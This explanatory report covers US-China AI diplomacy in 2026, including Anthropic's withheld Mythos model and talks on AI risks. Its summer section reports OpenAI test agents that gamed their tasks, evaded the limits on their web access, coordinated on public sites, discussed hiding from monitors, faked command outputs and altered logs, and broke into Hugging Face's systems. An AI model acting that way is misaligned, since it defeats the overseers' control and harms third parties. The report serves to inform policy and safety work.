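On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model that it had decided not to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering, and had often worked out how to exploit them.

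Three of the examples concern software that much of the world depends on. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. It also combined several weaknesses in the core of Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, in a way that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

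This evidence is firmer than the evidence for the espionage campaign, because the people who maintain these programs received the reports and fixed the flaws. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the details, so that outsiders can later confirm that the company had the information on that date. Claude models had also improved quickly, since an older one had been inventing passwords only seven months earlier.

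Anthropic withheld Mythos because the same skill that helps defenders find security flaws and fix them would help attackers find them too. The company wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. It also wanted to give defenders a head start. The independent software developer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

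Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to the model. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October Anthropic moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

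China benefited somewhat from Glasswing without being a member, because repairs to shared software such as Linux also protect Chinese servers once installed. But Chinese banks and telecoms also run software written in China. Glasswing's partners had little reason to inspect that software, and Chinese defenders could not use Mythos to inspect it themselves.

In April 2026, within weeks of the announcement, a representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic staff in Singapore and pressed the company to give Beijing access to Mythos. The approach came on the sidelines of an unofficial meeting on AI held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. Anthropic refused. The New York Times first reported the story on 12 May, citing unnamed people, and La Nación published a Spanish version, *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*.

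The request was unofficial, but American officials told the newspaper that the Chinese government had almost certainly approved and directed it. The National Security Council reacted with alarm. Anthropic would not discuss the episode, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with it. The refusal is easy to believe, because giving Beijing access would have contradicted the ban on Chinese customers that Anthropic had tightened in September. It is much less certain that Beijing was behind the request, since a scholar at a state-linked institute might have asked on instructions or because Mythos was being widely discussed in China.

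La Nación reports that Chinese officials argued more openly that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to guard their newest models so closely, since China needed them to find the weak points in its own critical infrastructure. Chinese analysts were also worried because they regard Anthropic as hostile to China. The Pentagon was on bad terms with the company too, and had announced that it would remove Anthropic's models from government networks after a dispute over their use. Former US officials gave some support to the Chinese fears, telling the newspaper that Washington hoped to keep the best chips from China for longer so that American intelligence agencies could use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. The National Security Agency was trying out the model that spring.

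In Beijing, Mythos made practical a danger that the Chinese delegation in Geneva had called academic. In a May essay, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, cited the model as an example of how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing and also warned of loss of control. The worry lasted into August, when *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described a government that promotes open AI to the world while privately fearing one closed American model.

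Mythos made talks more urgent, but Chinese interest in them predated Anthropic's announcement of the model. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

The change in Washington was sharper, since the administration had revoked Biden's order on its first day. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, call the model "apparently a gamechanger" and note that officials were now considering a government review of new models before their release. Shortly before Trump left for Beijing in May, a senior US official told reporters that AI and cybersecurity were high on the agenda and mentioned concerns about "the latest AI models".

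American officials had for years put the US lead over China at about six months. After Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5, some thought it had grown to between nine months and a year, though others warned that China tends to catch up fast. A government that believes it is pulling ahead has less to gain from shared limits and more to gain from talks on keeping such models away from third parties, which was the aim Bessent announced in May.

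### What the unofficial dialogues proposed

American and Chinese experts kept meeting throughout this period. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tsinghua CISS have held the longest-running dialogue, a Track 2 on AI and national security, since October 2019. In early 2026, four of its members published essays on the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors.

Chan wrote the lead essay in *AI risks from non-state actors*, building on remarks that the former US defence official Colin Kahl had made to the group. Chan describes an attack in which hundreds or thousands of agents search in parallel for weak points in a bank or a power company and write new code as they go, so that the defenders cannot keep up. Such an attack used to require a state or a large organisation, and Chan argues that a small group could now attempt it with tools that cost a few hundred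 dollars.

Chan proposes that the two countries agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, so that attackers cannot switch to whichever country's models have weaker restrictions. They would also share information about people who have tried to misuse the models, and set up emergency "AI hotlines". If a terrorist group attacked one country and made it look like the work of the other, a quick call could clear up the mistake before anyone retaliated.

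The three replies are friendly, but each includes a reservation. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, like Sullivan, expects agreements on AI to be hard to verify, and doubts such measures are enough while the major powers use advanced technology against one another. Qi Haotian, a Chinese member, would start with small, separate steps, such as parallel safety practices and joint discussion of scenarios, and objects to any scheme that would hold back poorer countries' development. Zheng Lefeng, another Chinese member, thinks two countries cannot contain a technology that spreads this easily, and wants them to take any understanding they reach to the United Nations.

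Zheng also calls for a return to official talks, and says the presidents' meeting in Busan "explicitly called for enhanced AI cooperation". This overstates what happened. Xi included AI in a list, but nothing in either government's account shows that Trump took it up.

None of the four essays contains a rule written for agents. Chan's guidelines would limit what a model may output, which suits a chatbot better than an agent. The danger from a chatbot is usually visible in a single answer, while the danger from an agent may lie in a sequence of actions. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign more from its sustained activity than from any one request. The essays are also about non-state actors, which leaves out the most awkward case, attacks by states. If Anthropic is right that a state was behind the 2025 campaign, an agreement on non-state actors would not have covered it.

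Other writers came closer to treating agents as a distinct problem. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS listed loss of control over agents among the cross-border risks the two countries should assess together. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and suggested technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate about incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander believe experts in both countries already agree, in very general terms, that the remedies for dangerous agents are to train them to do what people want and to confine them to environments where they can do little harm. They propose that government technical experts compare methods, including those for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. That summer, Craig Mundie would raise a monitoring proposal with Chinese counterparts.

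The most demanding proposals came from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, wanted red lines for the AI systems themselves. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should be able to act on its own to carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or comparable harm. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to agree on red lines that could be verified.

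The scientists' rule on cyberattacks depends on what a system can do, regardless of who runs it. It would therefore apply equally to an intelligence agency and a criminal gang, which probably explains why no published text from the official talks contains anything like it. Mythos must come close to breaking the rule, if it hasn't already. Keeping the model from the public does not change that, because the rule concerns ability rather than access.

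It is hard to establish how much of this reached the two governments, partly by design. One participant said that Track 2 talks give governments "total deniability", according to The Next Web's *US and China reportedly plan a fresh round of AI talks*. The clearest claim of influence concerns the period before 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva talks, but they do not describe how.

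For the later period, there are mainly resemblances between the essays and what officials said and did. Bessent's concern in May 2026 with keeping models from non-state actors matches the subject of the essays, and the incident channel that the governments agreed on in September looks much like the hotline Chan had proposed. But hotlines are among the oldest ideas in arms control, and any official worried about Mythos could have thought of non-state actors without the essays. A simpler explanation is that people with the same worries may have reached the same conclusions separately. R. David Edelman, an American who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue for seven years, says in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* that "mutual anxiety" about AI unites the two countries.

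The Singapore meeting is the best-documented case in these months of a government paying attention to unofficial talks. The White House heard within weeks what a think-tank scholar had asked for there, and took it as evidence that Beijing would try every way of getting access to the model.

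## The Beijing summit of May 2026 and the dispute over what a dialogue should do

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, during the first visit to China by a US president since Trump's in 2017. Officials on both sides said afterwards that government talks on AI would follow, but they described the purpose of the talks differently, and only China put the agreement in writing. Specialists in both countries argued over the next two months about what the talks should do.

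### What officials wanted beforehand

The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering regular meetings on AI. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the Journal named three subjects: unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Unexpected behaviour is the closest of these to runaway agents. The Wire China noted after the summit that neither government had confirmed the list.

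It isn't clear which side asked first. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* summarises the Journal's account, in which Washington was waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart for Bessent. Chen cited a source who said China had proposed the arrangement, with Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min, in charge. Either way, two finance ministries that do not specialise in AI were to lead the talks.

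American officials kept expectations low. On 10 May, Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade* that one official had called the visit a chance to "open up a conversation" and see whether the countries needed a channel of communication. Three days later, White House officials told Chen that systems like Mythos had made such a channel essential to avoid conflicts arising from their use, but did not describe how it would work. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents. The two militaries already have a hotline, but US officials complain that China often doesn't answer it.

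### What each side said and wrote

Bessent announced the talks on 14 May in a recorded interview with CNBC. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for AI to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* has the transcript. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system. This fear helps explain why a treasury secretary took up the issue. Bessent added that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world". He did not think there would be talks if China were ahead.

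Bessent did not say whether by a protocol he meant a signed document or simply a routine that officials follow. Trump was even vaguer, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". When one of them asked whether this meant biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he answered "Could be, yeah", according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026). He told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

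The White House fact sheet on the summit does not mention AI. It announces two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, along with 200 Boeing aircraft and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market. It also covers Iran and North Korea, so a narrow focus on trade cannot explain the omission.

China confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, when the state broadcaster CCTV asked about AI at the foreign ministry's daily briefing. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The two governments had also described their planned talks differently in 2023.

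| Item | Support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | Chinese ministry's text; Bessent aloud | 3 |
| A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent aloud | 2 |
| Guardrails, unspecified | Trump and Bessent aloud | 2 |
| Cyberattacks and spying by both states | Trump aloud | 2, but no agreement |
| A channel of communication on AI | Unnamed US officials before the summit | 1 |
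| Unexpected model behaviour and autonomous weapons | Unnamed sources before the summit | 1 |
| Autonomous agents by name | No official account | None |

### "What they do, we do too"

On the same flight, a reporter asked Trump whether he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi. Trump said he had, and that Xi had talked about American attacks in China. "What they do, we do too," Trump said. When asked whether he meant spying or attacks on infrastructure, he said spying. The reporter then brought up Chinese code hidden in American infrastructure. Trump replied "you don't know that", but conceded it was very possible and added that "we're doing things to them".

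The hidden code is one of Washington's most serious complaints about China. US officials believe that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon has broken into power grids and water plants so that it can disrupt them if China invades Taiwan. States generally expect to spy on one another, but code planted in a water plant for use in a war is closer to a weapon. Trump treated spying and planting such code as much the same, and cast doubt on his own officials' findings. Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) called his remarks a rare public acknowledgement of American operations against China.

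CSIS concludes that Xi turned the conversation from Chinese operations to American ones, and that Trump conceded parity between them. The transcript clearly shows Trump's concession, but the conclusion about Xi depends on one sentence of Trump's, since China published no account of the exchange. It is still plausible, because Xi had told Biden in Lima that China was itself a target.

After this, Washington can hardly ask Beijing to stop such operations on the ground that they are illegitimate. It would have to offer to give up some of its own, but CSIS notes that the first pillar of the administration's cyber strategy relies on offensive operations for deterrence. Restraint has little appeal for Chinese security companies either. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor describes these companies trying to close the gap with the leading American labs. Zhou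 Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, expects the winners to be those who first build new systems for attack and defence out of agents and computing power.

Trump's frankness could also have helped, because two governments cannot limit operations that both deny. In Lima, the US had made an accusation and China had denied it, which left nothing to negotiate. There is no sign that either side used this opportunity in Beijing. The exchange was not about AI, but if both countries spy and expect to be spied on, nothing in Trump's remark suggests that he would object to AI agents doing the spying.

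### How much should the talks try to settle?

The most ambitious aim in the American debate is a negotiated limit on AI itself. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute this aim to Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, but McGuire wants such limits only at the end of a long process. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that no effective agreement is possible now, because China believes it can catch up and nobody could verify its compliance. He would hold narrow talks on safety while tightening export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that a frightened Beijing would then accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on America's.

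Some evidence supports this. Bessent said that the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, and Chinese worry grew after Mythos. But a government may want to talk without being willing to accept limits. McGuire's bargain also requires the United States to restrain itself just when its lead gives it the least reason to. He points to the hotline and the partial test ban of 1963, which followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. The superpowers did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, however, and by then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

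McGuire does not treat agents separately from models. He calls modern models the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, so a limit on what models can do would presumably cover the agents built on them. He also thinks nuclear command is probably the only military use of AI that both countries would give up. If he is right, they are unlikely to renounce the offensive use of agents.

Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, wants the talks to prepare for crises. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and several other dangers. It is the only one of the main American proposals that would clearly apply to how a state uses its own agents.

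MacCarthy and Schonander consider a red line against sending agents into power grids too much to hope for in the next phase, and Trump's remark suggests why. It would forbid something that each government suspects the other of preparing and may want to keep for itself. Victims would also have to work out who had sent an agent, which outsiders could not do with the espionage campaign of 2025. Red lines can still be useful without inspections, because an opponent would know which intrusions would bring retaliation.

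The crisis mechanism would be easier to agree on than the red lines. CNAS, a US defence think tank, asks what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target (CNAS 2026). A government whose AI agents had done that would have a strong reason to call the other side, whatever the two had agreed about attacks in general.

MacCarthy and Schonander want government experts to meet regularly, without negotiating, to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the dangers they find. The agenda would be limited to hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would discuss agents only as faulty products that need better training and confinement. An agent that breaks into a ministry on an intelligence service's orders is working correctly, so it would fall outside the agenda.

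Secrecy is a bigger problem for talks of this kind than the risk of breakdown, which is low because neither side owes the other anything. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of frontier models' hacking abilities and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Asia Society adds that officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's main testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations while the order took effect. American experts might therefore be unable to explain how they test for hacking ability, the concern that had prompted the talks.

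Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues for what he calls "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He expects each country to make AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Talks would help both do this better and show each that the other was not ignoring the danger. He would share some methods even with an adversary, for instance one that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He mentions tests for models that deliberately evade a human operator's control, which would be useful for dealing with runaway agents.

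MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea of parallel action, and their positions differ little in practice. Parallel action works where caution benefits a country regardless of what the other does. No company wants its own agents to escape, so both countries have reason to prevent that. It works much less well where one side would hold back only if the other did too, as with offensive cyber operations. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough.

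Christina Knight and Scott Singer want the dialogue to begin with a shared understanding of the risks. Their Foreign Affairs essay, reposted by QOSHE as *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), covers agents in more detail than the other proposals do. They cite US government research in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. They argue that the danger grows when such a model runs many agents that can browse the web and access databases without supervision. They want the two countries to discuss how to test models inside such applications and how to restrict what agents can do, but to keep the specific methods for making models misbehave secret.

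This is a sensible division, though the two sides may disagree on the evidence, since Beijing has little reason to accept an American ranking that puts its models last. Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. After the scientist He Jiankui secretly edited the genes of twins born in 2018, China punished him and brought its rules closer to international ones. Doing so did not weaken China in its rivalry with the United States, but restricting agents might, especially if Chinese intelligence services use the same tools.

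Other Americans worried more about what the talks might produce. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supported crisis channels and voluntary norms but warned that finance ministries would be tempted to sign something that looked like a summit result.

### Chinese views

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected the talks to be broader than in 2024 and to include AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On military questions, he would build on the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons and perhaps extend it to other strategic systems, starting in unofficial meetings, but would not rush into detailed talks. He lists loss of control over agents among the non-military risks, so his agenda has much more room for agents that escape human control than for agents deployed by the PLA or US Cyber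 Command.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai written by three research assistants, observes that Bessent's protocol moves attention away from military and intelligence rivalry between the two states and towards a threat that both can acknowledge. It counts agents and automated cyber capabilities among the technologies advancing faster than the rules. Testing before release would miss many risks because, as the paper notes, they appear only after release.

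Cai Cuihong, the centre's deputy director, would go further. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she lists subjects including cyberattacks, loss of control in autonomous systems, and ways to report incidents. She does not limit the cyberattacks to those by non-state actors, which puts her closer to Triolo than to Bessent. She also warns against using AI security as an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI and open-source models.

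### Chips, copying and access

Sun and most of the American writers want to keep chip export controls out of the talks. The Fudan analysts call chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. On the flight home from the summit, Trump told reporters that Nvidia's H200 chip "didn't come up" and, moments later, that it did. The United States had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of these chips each. US rules require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials fear that someone could tamper with them there. Congress was also considering the MATCH Act, a bill to get allies to match US restrictions on chipmaking machines. Bessent led both the trade negotiations and the AI talks, so he would find it hard to keep the two subjects apart.

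The United States also accused China of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model. Shortly before the summit, the White House science office accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation. The Communist Party's main journal complained of a Western "systematic ecosystem blockade" against Chinese AI. Ng told Chen that common ground is hard to find when one side sees AI as a proliferation risk and the other sees containment as an attack. The accusation also complicated Bessent's protocol, which he wanted to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands, because the White House believed some Chinese AI companies were among those who shouldn't have them.

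Open-weight models are also a problem for the protocol. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run and alter the model, and the company cannot take it back. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so a rule against letting non-state actors have powerful models would fall mainly on China if it covered publication, and would leave a very large gap if it didn't. Open weights matter especially for agents, because Anthropic was able to stop the 2025 espionage campaign by banning accounts, which wouldn't work against an agent running on a downloaded model.

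MacCarthy and Schonander advise against pressing China on this, partly because the Trump administration encourages open models at home. They propose that experts from both countries work on making such models safer, which is still an unsolved problem. In July, however, the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

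The United States restricted access to its own models more abruptly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government used export control law to restrict foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable for everyone. Asia Society says the government acted because it feared that foreign adversaries and non-state actors would get around the safeguards, while the Washington Examiner links the decision to a hacking incident connected with China. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users.

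*How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime for AI models. It served the aim of Bessent's protocol, but it restricted access by nationality, so it shut out Chinese banks looking for security flaws in their own systems as well as criminals trying to rob them. Triolo calls Chinese access to the best American models "politically radioactive" in Washington, so the talks could offer Beijing little help with the weakness that worried it most.

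### Preparations in July

Bessent had expected talks to start within four to eight weeks of the summit, but that period ended around 10 July without a meeting. Later in July, Reuters reported, citing five unnamed sources, that the two governments were planning talks in September with Bessent leading the American side, according to Quartz (2026). The talks would take place before Xi's visit to the United States, planned for 24 September. *US and China Set for September AI Talks Amid Security Tensions* reported that the agenda, location and participating agencies were still undecided.

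China's choice of delegate was also uncertain. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, who sits on the Communist Party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee. His rank would give the talks authority, but they worry that sending him would also make the talks more political and less technical, as in Geneva.

Triolo told Reuters that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem and that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Even a shared definition of a frontier model would not settle whether the talks covered agents.

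## Summer 2026: incidents with runaway agents and the preparation of the first AI talks

On 21 July 2026, Reuters first reported the plan for September talks, according to Asia Times. On the same day, OpenAI announced that agents built on its models had broken into another company. The two governments were therefore already preparing to meet when the public first heard of runaway agents on this scale, but the incidents changed what they planned to discuss.

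### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The company had already contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It detected the intrusion with AI that separates real warning signs from routine activity, then used its own agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

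The attack had started during a test that, according to OpenAI's technical report, measured how well its models could hack. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release. The agents looked for ways to cheat on their tasks, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold useful material. They ran code on 41 components of Hugging Face's live systems, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of machines.

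| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving notes for one another on an internal OpenAI service; some reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26 June to 5 July | Took control of the service and overloaded it | Staff received an alert on 27 June but let the test go on; they took the service offline on 5 July, after it had failed |
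| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July and did not notice the break-in |
| 16 July | Still had a foothold in OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19 to 21 July | Gained wider control of OpenAI's systems on 19 July | An alert that day led OpenAI to the connection; it told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

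OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Its monitoring tools had worked at least in part, since staff discovered in June that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what this meant.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese bank and Beijing had called Washington that day, American officials could have truthfully said that they knew nothing about the attack, and so could OpenAI. The usefulness of a direct line between governments is limited by what the companies know and are willing to tell officials.

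OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, work at its offices for six days. They published their results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and Greenblatt (2026) summarised them in a post of the same title. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

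The investigators' findings only partly support the widely repeated claim that the agents forged logs to cover their tracks. The agents altered some logs, but the investigators did not see them change the records from which OpenAI produced its transcripts. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had made a command appear to return something it had not. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were only testing the trick, and it was easy to spot. The agents' efforts to cover their tracks were mostly aimed at the automatic scorer, which they wrongly expected to disqualify them for cheating. Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, a company that found altered logs on its own servers could not know this and would reasonably suspect a spy agency.

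How much the inquiry could find out is also disputed. OpenAI set its terms, which covered the agents' behaviour during roughly one week in July and left out the earlier message boards, the continuing break-in at OpenAI itself and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The researchers took no payment and were open about these limits. Their account of what the agents did is probably the best available, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

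### The German website

The second incident began before the first but only became public afterwards. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that a swarm of OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board. The site was largely dormant, and anyone could edit it. OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to write on it, and they found a way around this. They swapped answers to their tasks, shared ways of getting past OpenAI's restrictions and discussed how to hide from human monitors. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

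Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by the agents, while TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives roughly 18,000 posts. The agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. They chose the names themselves, so the number of names is not a count of agents.

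The moderator was the first person known to have noticed, and saw what looked like spam on 2 June (Business Today, 2026). Nearly three months later, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the pages while searching the internet for agents doing things they shouldn't.

The researchers' case against OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to the company, much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly. But anyone can invent a name or rent space on Azure. The timing was stronger evidence, because the agents' activity collapsed the day after OpenAI found out, according to the researchers' report, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*. OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September.

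OpenAI has not said when it first knew of the incident. Unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had kept the matter quiet for weeks and that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considers the agents' tampering with the site attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes this.

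Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose either incident. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from the company, but did not say when. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but TNW points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either.

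Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found traces of agents on other sites but could not link most of the agents to any company. In October, researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that was collecting information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Most known cases come from American companies, though that may partly reflect which companies disclose them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese labs are afraid to reveal anything that might hurt their reputation.

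### Agents enter the planned agenda

On the day it broke the wiki story, Reuters also reported that the United States hoped to use the talks to discuss cooperation on monitoring "AI-directed cyberattacks". Washington had suggested that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also planned to raise distillation and the prospect of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. All of this came from one unnamed source, so it falls in the lowest of the five grades of evidence.

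It was still a change from May, when Bessent had spoken of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The summer's incidents at OpenAI involved the company's own models, not models stolen by a terrorist group. Neither government has said publicly that the incidents prompted the new subject, but the timing makes it likely. The phrase "AI-directed cyberattacks" could cover attacks by runaway agents, by criminals using agents and by the two countries' own intelligence services. The reported proposal would make the labs responsible for policing, which suggests that it is aimed at the first two.

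Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the AI talks mattered to them, and they saw the talks as a major result for the leaders' summit later that month, Reuters reported. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said they were worried that the United States might not regulate its most advanced models enough. China's internet regulator had just warned of extreme loss-of-control risks, and in mid-September the country's spy chief wrote that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that this reflected private thinking inside Xi's government (*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, 2026).

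Nikkei Asia reported a few days after Reuters that Beijing also wanted to reopen the question of export controls. TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* summarises the Nikkei article, which also cited unnamed people.

Reuters' sources expected the talks in mid-September, but a White House official said there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". The talks took place on 20 September as part of a round of trade negotiations. The official may have been technically right, if nothing was fixed at the time or if the White House considered it a trade meeting. Reuters' sources were right about Bessent's role and only slightly off about the timing.

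### What monitoring agents in real time would require

According to Nikkei, Craig Mundie proposed that the United States and China monitor AI agents in real time under a joint framework to prevent attacks. TNW describes this as Mundie's own initiative, not the administration's, though he was also sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

No detailed version of the proposal is public, but the summer's incidents show roughly what it would require. AI labs would have to record what their agents do, and preferably the reasoning the agents write down as they work. They would need other AI systems to check these records, because people cannot read them fast enough. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, but its test ran without them. It now plans to monitor agents' written reasoning much more widely. This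 method may become less useful, however, because Nolan reports that in OpenAI's tests of its next model, Astra, the model's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

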